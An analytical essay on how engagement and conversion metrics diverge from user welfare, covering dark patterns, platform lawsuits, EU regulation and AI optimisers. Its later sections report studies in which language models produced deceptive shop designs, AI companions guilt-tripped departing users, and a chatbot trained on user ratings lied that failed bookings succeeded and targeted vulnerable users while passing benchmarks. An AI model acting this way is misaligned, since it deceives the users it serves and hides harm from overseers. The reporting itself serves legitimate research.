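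The model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item until its interest runs out, and nothing for the rest of the session. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. For every item, it also gives up W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead.

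A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, on average 1/(1−q) items, each with a net value of v̄ − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going while the impulsive self stays hooked. That adds p/(1−p) items on average, each a loss of W. The expected session length T and the expected net utility S are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

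The reflective self foresees all this. If E[S] is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

With an item value of 1.5, an outside option of 1 and q = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and brings a gain of 2.5. If p is 0.5, the second phase adds one unwanted item, which makes the session 6 items long and reduces the net utility to 1.5. Raising p to 0.7 lengthens the session to 7.3 items and cuts the utility to 0.17. At p = 0.75 the utility would be −0.5, so the user quits. The tipping point is at p ≈ 0.714, where the session is 7.5 items long and the utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

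They call p the *moreishness* of the content, q its *span* and v̄ its *value*. The table compares three ways of lengthening the same session:

| Change | v̄ | q | p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| More moreish items | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Items that stay interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.842 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.16 |
| Padding: longer interest, less value per item | 1.2 | 0.842 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.27 |

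An A/B test on session length would show the same 22% gain for all three changes. The padded version is like a recipe spread over several screens. It doesn't depend on weakness of will, since the user wants to reach the end and the app makes getting there take longer. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, the most engaging content has one of these two faults whenever it differs from the best content. It is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

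It follows that engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p is never above 0.05, values are within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best session has five items, their bound implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most 0.28 out of about 2.5. A reference tool or a banking app may well meet these conditions, but a video feed probably doesn't.

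Gripping content is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness is not bad in itself. Suppose v̄ = 1.5 + 0.8p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, watching 6 items for a utility of 3.5, compared with 2.5 at p = 0. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.86, where the user watches 10.9 items for a utility of zero. A loop that starts from dull content and maximises engagement would therefore make the user better off until p reaches 0.5.

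The model assumes that the user quits as soon as a visit stops being worthwhile. Real people would leave at different points, and many would take months to notice, so a two-week test could end long before they do. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which is open to dispute. Someone who says she regrets an evening of videos may only think she ought to regret it.

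### Creators respond to the ranking

Outside creators make the content on YouTube and TikTok, and they have reason to make what ranks well. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a contest in which each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort. Users gain from quality and lose from tricks. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would find at least as good as doing something else. Each creator's net gain is a fixed reward for being shown, minus the effort spent.

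In this model, higher-quality content also contains more tricks. Users get more from better content, so its creator can add more tricks before they leave. Immorlica and colleagues found the same positive correlation in a set of tweets. They also show that average quality can fall when tricks take more effort to produce.

Engagement ranking can leave users worse off than picking at random among the items they would accept. In the simplest case, all users tolerate tricks equally, and content made with no effort is already worth something to them, say 1 unit. Under random recommendation, creators gain nothing from extra effort, so they make none and users get 1. Under engagement ranking, a creator might add 2 units of quality and then 3 units of tricks, since using fewer tricks than users will tolerate would let a rival rank higher. Users then get 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, although the content is better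 made. If users differ in how much they tolerate, engagement ranking can be better for them than random recommendation. A creator who wants to reach the less tolerant users has to limit the tricks, so the more tolerant users keep part of the benefit of quality.

Once creators have adjusted to how a platform ranks content, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking to maximise engagement. However, Immorlica and colleagues concede that platforms often cannot observe quality directly.

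An ordinary A/B test does not measure how creators change their work in response to a new target. Both groups of users draw on the same catalogue, and creators have no reason to adapt to an experiment on a few per cent of viewers. They adapt after the launch, when there is no longer a control group seeing the old content.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets that an engagement ranking showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and recorded two sets of tweets for each: the top of the user's personalised timeline and the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets without being told which set each came from.

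In the personalised timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones.

Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The two-selves model would predict roughly this result for a mixed feed, where engagement tracks value for some content but not for other content. The result also counts against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people rubbish.

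What people say they want is also a flawed proxy. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each reader said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking removed more tweets from the other political side, so it might have strengthened echo chambers.

In a much larger experiment, reported in 2023, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Removing engagement ranking therefore doesn't by itself produce a better feed. The users' political attitudes barely changed over the three months, so the experiment did not find the political harm that critics often attribute to engagement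 ranking.

### How much use do people want to undo?

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate moreishness by asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed. In their notation, the difference is p/(1−p). This difference would be a poor target to minimise, because it would be zero if users never visited, but it helps show which kind of content a platform has.

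In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report an experiment that tracked how much time about 2,000 American Android users spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. They gave others a tool to limit their own future use, but did not pay them for setting limits.

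The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three after that, which suggests that people had partly lost a habit. The limits are more relevant to revealed preference. People with no conflict between their two selves would not need them, yet participants who could set limits reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

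That figure supports both sides. If users would rather not spend nearly a third of their time on these apps, a loop that maximises time could raise its metric substantially by adding use they don't want. But over two thirds of the time is not a failure of self-control, and for that part it may be reasonable to infer that people value what they use. The estimate depends on the model and comes from volunteers in the spring and summer of 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people used their phones. It is also an average over existing use, while the relevant figure for a loop is the unwanted share of each additional minute. That share could be far higher than 31%, since people probably already spend the time they want most.

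### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to solve the problem by changing its metric. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing, and warned that time on the site would probably fall. The reasoning was sensible, since the company cited research linking active contact with friends to well-being.

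Facebook's system could not measure how meaningful interactions were, so it counted them. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Arguments scored highly because they produce long comments. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now spread further. The parties' shift is the creators' response from the model of Immorlica and colleagues, and a test comparing two groups of readers would not have detected it.

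The documents don't show how much of the anger the new metric caused. Politics was becoming more bitter in many countries at the time, and the parties' statements are their own accounts of what happened. Facebook replied that people can exploit any optimisation to some extent and that it had a team to deal with this.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had later lowered the weight of the angry-face reaction in steps, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not fall. The 2018 score still measured engagement, though it favoured interactions that took more effort, and effort turned out to be a poor sign of whether an interaction was meaningful.

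### AI companions that won't say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and how long a conversation lasts depends on what the chatbot writes next. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied 1,200 farewells by users of six popular apps and found that the companions answered manipulatively in 37% of cases. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the companion physically holding the user back.

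The researchers then tested such replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults across several experiments. Compared with a neutral farewell, the manipulative ones raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or because they were angry and wanted to object, rather than because they enjoyed the chat. A metric based on message logs would count the angry replies as engagement too.

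Participants also reported a stronger intention to stop using apps that behaved this way, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. The tactic might therefore be unprofitable in the long run, though intentions in an experiment are weak evidence of what paying users do. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, showed no manipulation, so the behaviour is not inherent in the technology. Replika, another of the six, replied that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks.

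The study does not show that anyone asked for these replies. They could have come from training on human dialogue, in which people plead with each other to stay, or from tuning on conversation length. Whatever the origin, if some versions of a companion plead and others don't, a loop that maximises session length will keep the ones that plead. Users' immediate approval is not a safe substitute either. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

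### The American lawsuits

Thousands of plaintiffs in the United States argue that social media companies designed their products to be compulsive. In the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury had delivered another verdict the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed. Meta disputes the finding that it set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

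Since then the companies have mostly settled. The largest settlement came in August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, when Meta agreed to pay states $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million. In the next Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta at the end of October and Snap on 2 November. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Carolina Rossini points out that a settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a particular feature harmed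 her. The one Los Angeles verdict is therefore weak evidence of how engagement design affects people in general.

The cases are more useful for their evidence about goals. The K.G.M. jury saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. He testified that Meta used to give its teams such goals but had since changed its approach. In Oakland, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar said the company had continued to design its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental health. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety.

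According to documents quoted in a 2024 complaint by Kentucky, TikTok judged a tool that prompts teenagers after an hour of use mainly by public trust, as shown by media coverage, rather than by reduced use. Average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107, according to the documents. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

Meta's proposed settlement would directly limit time on app for children's accounts through a hard daily cap. It would also enforce pauses, block push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limit displays such as like counts. A loop told to maximise minutes would have to treat the cap as a fixed constraint on those accounts. Pauses are less restrictive. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break is like an item with low moreishness and low value, so it helps people who are stuck in a very moreish feed and does little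 for anyone else.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission has challenged platform design under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, in February, July and November 2026. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

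The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constant new content puts people into "autopilot mode", which is close to the impulsive self in the model. It also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok already logs these figures, so the data behind an engagement target could also provide warnings about it, if someone treats a rise in use at 2 a.m. as a sign of harm. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

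The November findings deal with "rabbit holes", in which the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They attribute the harm to repetition. Checking individual videos would not detect it, nor would a metric that scores each recommendation separately. The Commission also says tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

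Martin also describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had developed changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects and withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review can't establish that the changes would have saved him. But an A/B test of a protective feature always leaves some people without it, and a loop that tests continuously needs a rule for when that stops being acceptable.

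As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. This directly rejects revealed preference, and officials told journalists they believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" matters because a feed that gave 99% of the weight to watch time and 1% to a survey might comply, even though its optimisation target would be nearly the same as watch time alone.

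## Conversion as a target

Conversion is the share of users who complete an action the operator wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Shops and subscription services use it as a target because it is close to revenue and a test can measure it within days. Conversion records a single decision, whereas engagement adds up many small choices and falls when someone tires of an app and stays away. A woman who subscribes to a recipe app because she mistook the button for a link to a free recipe counts as much as one who compared five apps first, and she still counts after she cancels. The metric therefore misleads when people lack the relevant facts, agree by accident, or soon regret what they chose.

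### Three ways to raise it

An operator can raise conversion by improving the offer, removing friction or distorting the choice. Let w be the share of visitors who would want the subscription if they understood its terms, s the share of those people who finish signing up, and u the share of all other visitors who sign up anyway. Then

$$\text{conversion} = w\,s + (1-w)\,u$$

A better offer, such as a lower price, raises w. A shorter form raises s, because fewer interested people give up halfway. A box that is already ticked raises u. The table shows illustrative numbers for 10,000 visitors:

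| Change | w | s | u | Wanted sign-ups | Unwanted sign-ups | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 80% | 0.2% | 480 | 19 | 5.0% |
| Better offer | 6.9% | 80% | 0.2% | 552 | 19 | 5.7% |
| Less friction | 6% | 92% | 0.2% | 552 | 19 | 5.7% |
| Distorted choice | 6% | 80% | 0.96% | 480 | 90 | 5.7% |

An A/B test on conversion gives the same result for all three changes, however many people take part, because one number cannot determine w, s and u. In the last row, every additional subscriber is someone who did not want to subscribe. The operator needs other data to find this out, such as refunds and complaints after sign-up.

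### Experiments on dark patterns

A design that raises u is a dark pattern, meaning that it leads users into choices they would not make if the options were plain. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) measured how well such designs work in two experiments on representative samples of Americans, with roughly 2,000 people in the first and nearly 4,000 in the second.

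Participants in the first experiment answered questions about privacy and then received an offer of a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first and later for a monthly fee. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that they believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers took no payments and told everyone the truth at the end. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design labelled acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button for other options. The aggressive design added screens that people could not skip straight away and a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the acceptance rates to California's privacy regulator:

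| Design | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

Since the researchers assigned people at random, about 11% of each group would have accepted the plain offer. So at least 15 of every 26 acceptances under the mild design came from people who would have refused the plain offer, and at least 31 of every 42 under the aggressive one.

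The researchers also asked participants to rate their mood on a seven-point scale. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not. An operator who looked only for annoyed users would have rejected the aggressive design and kept the mild one, which more than doubled acceptance. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design.

Price made little difference to acceptance once dark patterns were in place, which is hard to explain if people were weighing up the offer. Operators can check for this in their own products by varying the price at random and measuring whether acceptance changes. If it hardly changes, the design is probably affecting acceptance more than the offer is.

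The second experiment compared individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while messages urging people to act at once did not increase purchases. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found similar results outside a survey, using a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie banners as people browsed. Even without dark patterns, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while changing only the visual elements had smaller effects. The size of these effects surely varies between products, since accepting cookies has no immediate drawback and a survey participant may click through faster than a shopper.

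### Amazon Prime

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, a paid membership that renews automatically. The FTC alleged that confusing interfaces led people to enrol without knowing it, and that Amazon deliberately made cancelling difficult.

According to the complaint, Amazon repeatedly offered customers Prime during checkout, and the option to buy without it was often harder to find. In some cases, the purchase button was not clearly labelled as also starting a subscription. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that, according to the amended complaint, about 35 million people were enrolled this way.

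Amazon reportedly called its Prime cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Customers had to go through several screens, decline special offers and confirm their decision more than once, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

Some Amazon employees objected in writing. In documents that came to light before the trial, one described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world", and another called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because those changes would have hurt the company's results. An A/B test on sign-ups would have supported such decisions, since a clearer page loses the people who would have subscribed by accident.

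Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He also rejected several of its defences, including the argument that the law was too vague. The jury trial began on 22 September 2025 and ended on its fourth day with a $2.5 billion settlement, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. Amazon also agreed to add a clear button for declining Prime and to pay for an independent supervisor, according to ARY News' *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers*.

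Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* quotes Amazon spokesman Mark Blafkin as saying that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" and that it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple. No jury decided how many of the 35 million had enrolled by accident. The FTC, which was suing Amazon, also selected the remarks that include "an unspoken cancer", though it is difficult to think of an innocent context for that phrase.

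### Rules on cancellation and deceptive design

The FTC sued partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires clear consent and simple cancellation for online subscriptions. In 2024 the agency adopted a more detailed "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before it took effect. Bode (2026), in *click to cancel*, sees the ruling as part of a political attack on regulators, though the court's stated reason was that the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. New York City passed similar rules in July 2026, and Williams (2026), in *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*, describes wide support for such laws elsewhere. A company that sells subscriptions nationwide therefore has to follow the 2010 law and a growing set of local rules.

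The European Commission proposed broader rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every online subscription would need a termination button, companies would have to send reminders before renewals, and free trials could not become paid plans unless the customer actively accepts. The proposal also lists designs that would always be illegal, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. The Commission could extend this list without new legislation.

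The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not taken positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The maximum fine would be 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Two provisions of the proposal matter particularly for automated loops. Article 10 would prohibit any interface that is *likely* to deceive or manipulate consumers, whereas Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate users. If a loop generated a misleading page and kept it because sales rose, there might be no designer who knew the page was misleading, but the page could still breach Article 10. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues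 (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this includes interface design. The ban would presumably cover a loop that kept moving the termination button until fewer people found it.

### Language models asked to sell more

Language models can produce dark patterns without being asked for them. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 people to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT. Each participant first generated a product overview or a checkout page, then twice asked for changes that would serve a business goal. The prompts were neutrally worded, such as a request to increase the likelihood of customers signing up to a newsletter. All 20 resulting sites contained at least one deceptive design, with a mean of 5 per site and a maximum of 9. These designs included countdown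 timers and invented customer reviews. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer across all the sessions, and only four participants expressed concern about what it had made. The study had no comparison group with a different goal, so it does not show how much the business goal contributed.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, did vary the goal. They asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 kinds of shop component, such as a search panel or a membership form. Some prompts added nine business rules, among them to maximise sales, conversion and time on site. Others added seven usability rules or nothing. Designers then examined all 1,080 components and counted a pattern only if at least two of them had identified it. A second study, with six of the component types and two of the models, tried three instructions meant to prevent deception:

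| Instruction added to the prompt | Components with a deceptive design, first study | Same, on the second study's smaller selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Nine business rules | 68.3% | – |
| Seven usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | – | 48.6% |
| Six rules spelling out what deception is | – | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values, such as autonomy and informed consent | – | 38.9% |

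The business rules raised the share by 15.8 percentage points and the total number of deceptive patterns from 294 to 504. The effect of the usability rules was too small to distinguish from chance, understandably, since a rule such as "high visibility" can justify a glaring "Buy" button. The three protective instructions did better, but the differences in the second study were not statistically significant either. With the twelve values, the number of deceptive components fell from 22 of 36 to 11 for Gemini but stayed at 17 for DeepSeek, so an operator can't assume that a protective sentence in the prompt works on every model.

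The type of component mattered even more than the instruction. All 72 deal banners contained a deceptive design, compared with 82% of the cancellation pages and only 6% of the search panels. Some cancellation pages offered only a button to *pause* the membership.

These rates should be discounted somewhat. Even the basic prompt asked for components that closely resembled those of real shops, which use dark patterns. The designers also counted colours chosen to create urgency, which many people would regard as ordinary advertising. They relied partly on each model's written explanation of its design, for instance to judge whether a sign-up form would block the page. *Design Theater* (2026) examined 120 interfaces from five AI design tools and found that such explanations often did not match what the tools had built. All four models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones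 may behave differently.

Most of the additional patterns under the business rules were visual, and Farronato and colleagues found that purely visual changes had smaller effects than hiding options. The average deceptive page may therefore do little harm, but an optimisation loop keeps the pages that convert best, so it is more likely to keep a form that blocks the exit than one with a red button. Ordinary software tests do not stop this, because a manipulative page can run without errors. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a model that checks generated pages for such designs and could block them before release. The problem also extends to text, since developers can train language models directly to write copy that sells, as *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) did.

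### Automated conversion testing as a product

Companies were selling tools to raise conversion long before AI agents could design tests. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, found vendors that openly advertised deception. One had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" about generating fake orders that a shop could display to make its products look popular.

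The newer products automate the experiments. EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes a former e-commerce chief executive who built a system of AI agents that generates, runs and analyses website tests on its own. The system reportedly won seven tests out of seven, compared with a typical win rate of around 30%. This is an industry claim, and Drew Marconi, who praised the record at an industry event, runs the testing company Intelligems and has a commercial interest in making experiments look worthwhile.

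Seven tests are few, but the result is hard to dismiss as luck. If each test had an independent 30% chance of winning, all seven would win about once in 4,600 attempts. However, Marconi singled out this user as perhaps the best he had seen, and among 1,000 shops that each ran seven such tests, the chance that at least one would win all seven is about one in five. Even if the system is better than usual, seven wins are compatible with a true win rate of 60%.

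The larger difficulty is that any of the three changes in the first table can count as a win, and the win rate does not include refunds, cancellations or regret. Most honest ideas fail because it is hard to guess what customers want, whereas hiding the "No thanks" button raises conversion whether or not the product is any good. An unusually high win rate could therefore come from excellent ideas or from dependable tricks. Nothing suggests that this system used tricks, but a buyer should still ask how many of the extra customers kept what they bought, and compare that with the control group.

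### Hard cases

A free trial can produce a conversion without the customer deciding to pay. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines negative option billing as treating a customer's silence as agreement to be charged. *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* (Nordqvist, 2026) compares two versions of a 14-day trial. One takes the customer's card details on the first day and charges the card automatically at the end. The other stops the paid features until the customer has seen the price and chosen to continue.

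If 1,000 people start each version, and 400 pay in the first but only 250 in the second, the extra 150 include people who forgot the date and people who liked the product and were glad not to lose access on day 15. The automatic charge therefore distorts some choices and makes others easier. Nordqvist notes that under the European proposal a company would need to track who confirms the paid plan and how many of them stay beyond the first bill. Staying is weaker evidence when renewal is automatic, because someone who forgot the first charge may forget the second. Subscribers who keep paying but never open the app are a better sign that something is wrong.

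*Default tips* are harder because no screen is neutral. If a café's payment terminal preselects 20%, some customers accept it to avoid the arithmetic, some assume it is the local custom, and others pay it because people in the queue are watching. An empty field also affects the result, since people who have to type an amount may not bother. The operator has to choose a reference screen before it can call any other screen distorted. A sensible one would show several amounts and "no tip" at the same size. If tips fall sharply when "no tip" moves from behind a "custom amount" button to the main screen, some customers were tipping under the old design when they would rather have refused. The operator may be more willing to accept this because the money goes to the staff, but customers' choice is no freer as a result.

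A donation prompt at checkout often works through guilt, but guilt alone does not distort the choice. A photograph of a flooded village may make someone uncomfortable while giving her an accurate reason to donate. It is different if the only way to refuse is a button reading "I don't care about flood victims", because that makes refusing unpleasant and gives her no information. The same distinction applies to cancellation pages. Chen and colleagues counted a list of benefits a departing member would lose as a mild form of deceptive design, but some members would want to see that list before they left.

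Finally, a shop can make its *checkout so fast that returns rise*. Suppose one-tap buying raises s in the earlier model from 80% to 95%, but also raises u from 0.2% to 0.6% through accidental and impulsive orders. Per 10,000 visitors, wanted orders rise from 480 to 570 and unwanted ones from 19 to 56. If customers return exactly the unwanted orders, the return rate more than doubles, from 3.8% to 9.0%. The new checkout may still be an improvement, because 90 more people got what they wanted and 37 more had to return an order. A short period in which customers could undo an order might keep most of the benefit and avoid many of the returns. A test on conversion alone would instead favour a change that increased unwanted orders. If u rose to 2%, there would be 188 of them, and conversion would climb from 6.3% to 7.6%.

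## What changes when an AI agent pursues the metric

The actions available to an optimiser limit the harm a bad metric can do. A *tuner* adjusts settings engineers have defined, such as how many reminders the recipe app sends each week. A *code-writing agent* edits the product itself, so it can add a screen or a rule that nobody listed in advance. A *customer-facing agent* sells, negotiates or handles complaints, and writes each message for its recipient. One system can do several of these jobs. YouTube's agent, for instance, is a tuner when it sets parameters and a code-writing agent when it rewrites its reward.

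### More actions, more ways to raise the number

Let A be the set of actions open to an optimiser and B a larger set that contains A. With more actions to choose from, the best score on the metric M can only stay the same or rise:

$$\max_{x \in A} M(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B} M(x)$$

No such inequality holds for G, the true value of the winning action. Suppose the recipe app's target is renewals. The code-writing agent can also change settings, and the customer-facing agent can do all of that and talk to subscribers. The numbers in the table are illustrative:

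| Action | First available to | Renewals | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send two reminders a week | Tuner | +1 | +1 |
| Speed up the recipe search | Code-writing agent | +3 | +3 |
| Bury the cancel button | Code-writing agent | +5 | −4 |
| Help a subscriber plan the week's meals | Customer-facing agent | +4 | +5 |
| Falsely tell people that cancelling wipes their saved recipes | Customer-facing agent | +8 | −7 |

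If each optimiser takes the action that produces the most renewals, the tuner sends reminders, the code-writing agent makes the button hard to find and the customer-facing agent lies. Across the three, renewals rise from +1 to +5 to +8, while true value falls from +1 to −4 to −7. But the best honest action also improves, from +1 to +5, which is why a company would want a more capable agent. The choice of objective therefore matters more as the optimiser becomes more capable.

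An agent's work is also harder to review. An engineer can test a setting at its extreme values or open a new checkout page before it goes live, but nobody can read every message from an agent that writes thousands a day, and it may treat two customers quite differently.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot to win thumbs-up ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios before training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round they collected conversations, then trained the chatbot towards replies users liked and away from replies users disliked.

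Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the chatbot told the user it had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave worse ratings when they heard about it. In therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence in people who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The background stories portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible, but the chatbot still targeted them without that label. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

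An operator looking at averages would have the same difficulty. If half the conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users turn harmful, the harmful ones make up 1% of all conversations, and the users in them press thumbs-up.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them.

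The experiment is now two years old and involved no real users. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one model. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update has since shown a milder form of the problem in a real product, and later studies have used commercial and political targets instead of thumbs-up ratings.

### Training on sales, votes and attention

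In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different life stories. Each compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news article, explained their thoughts and picked one.

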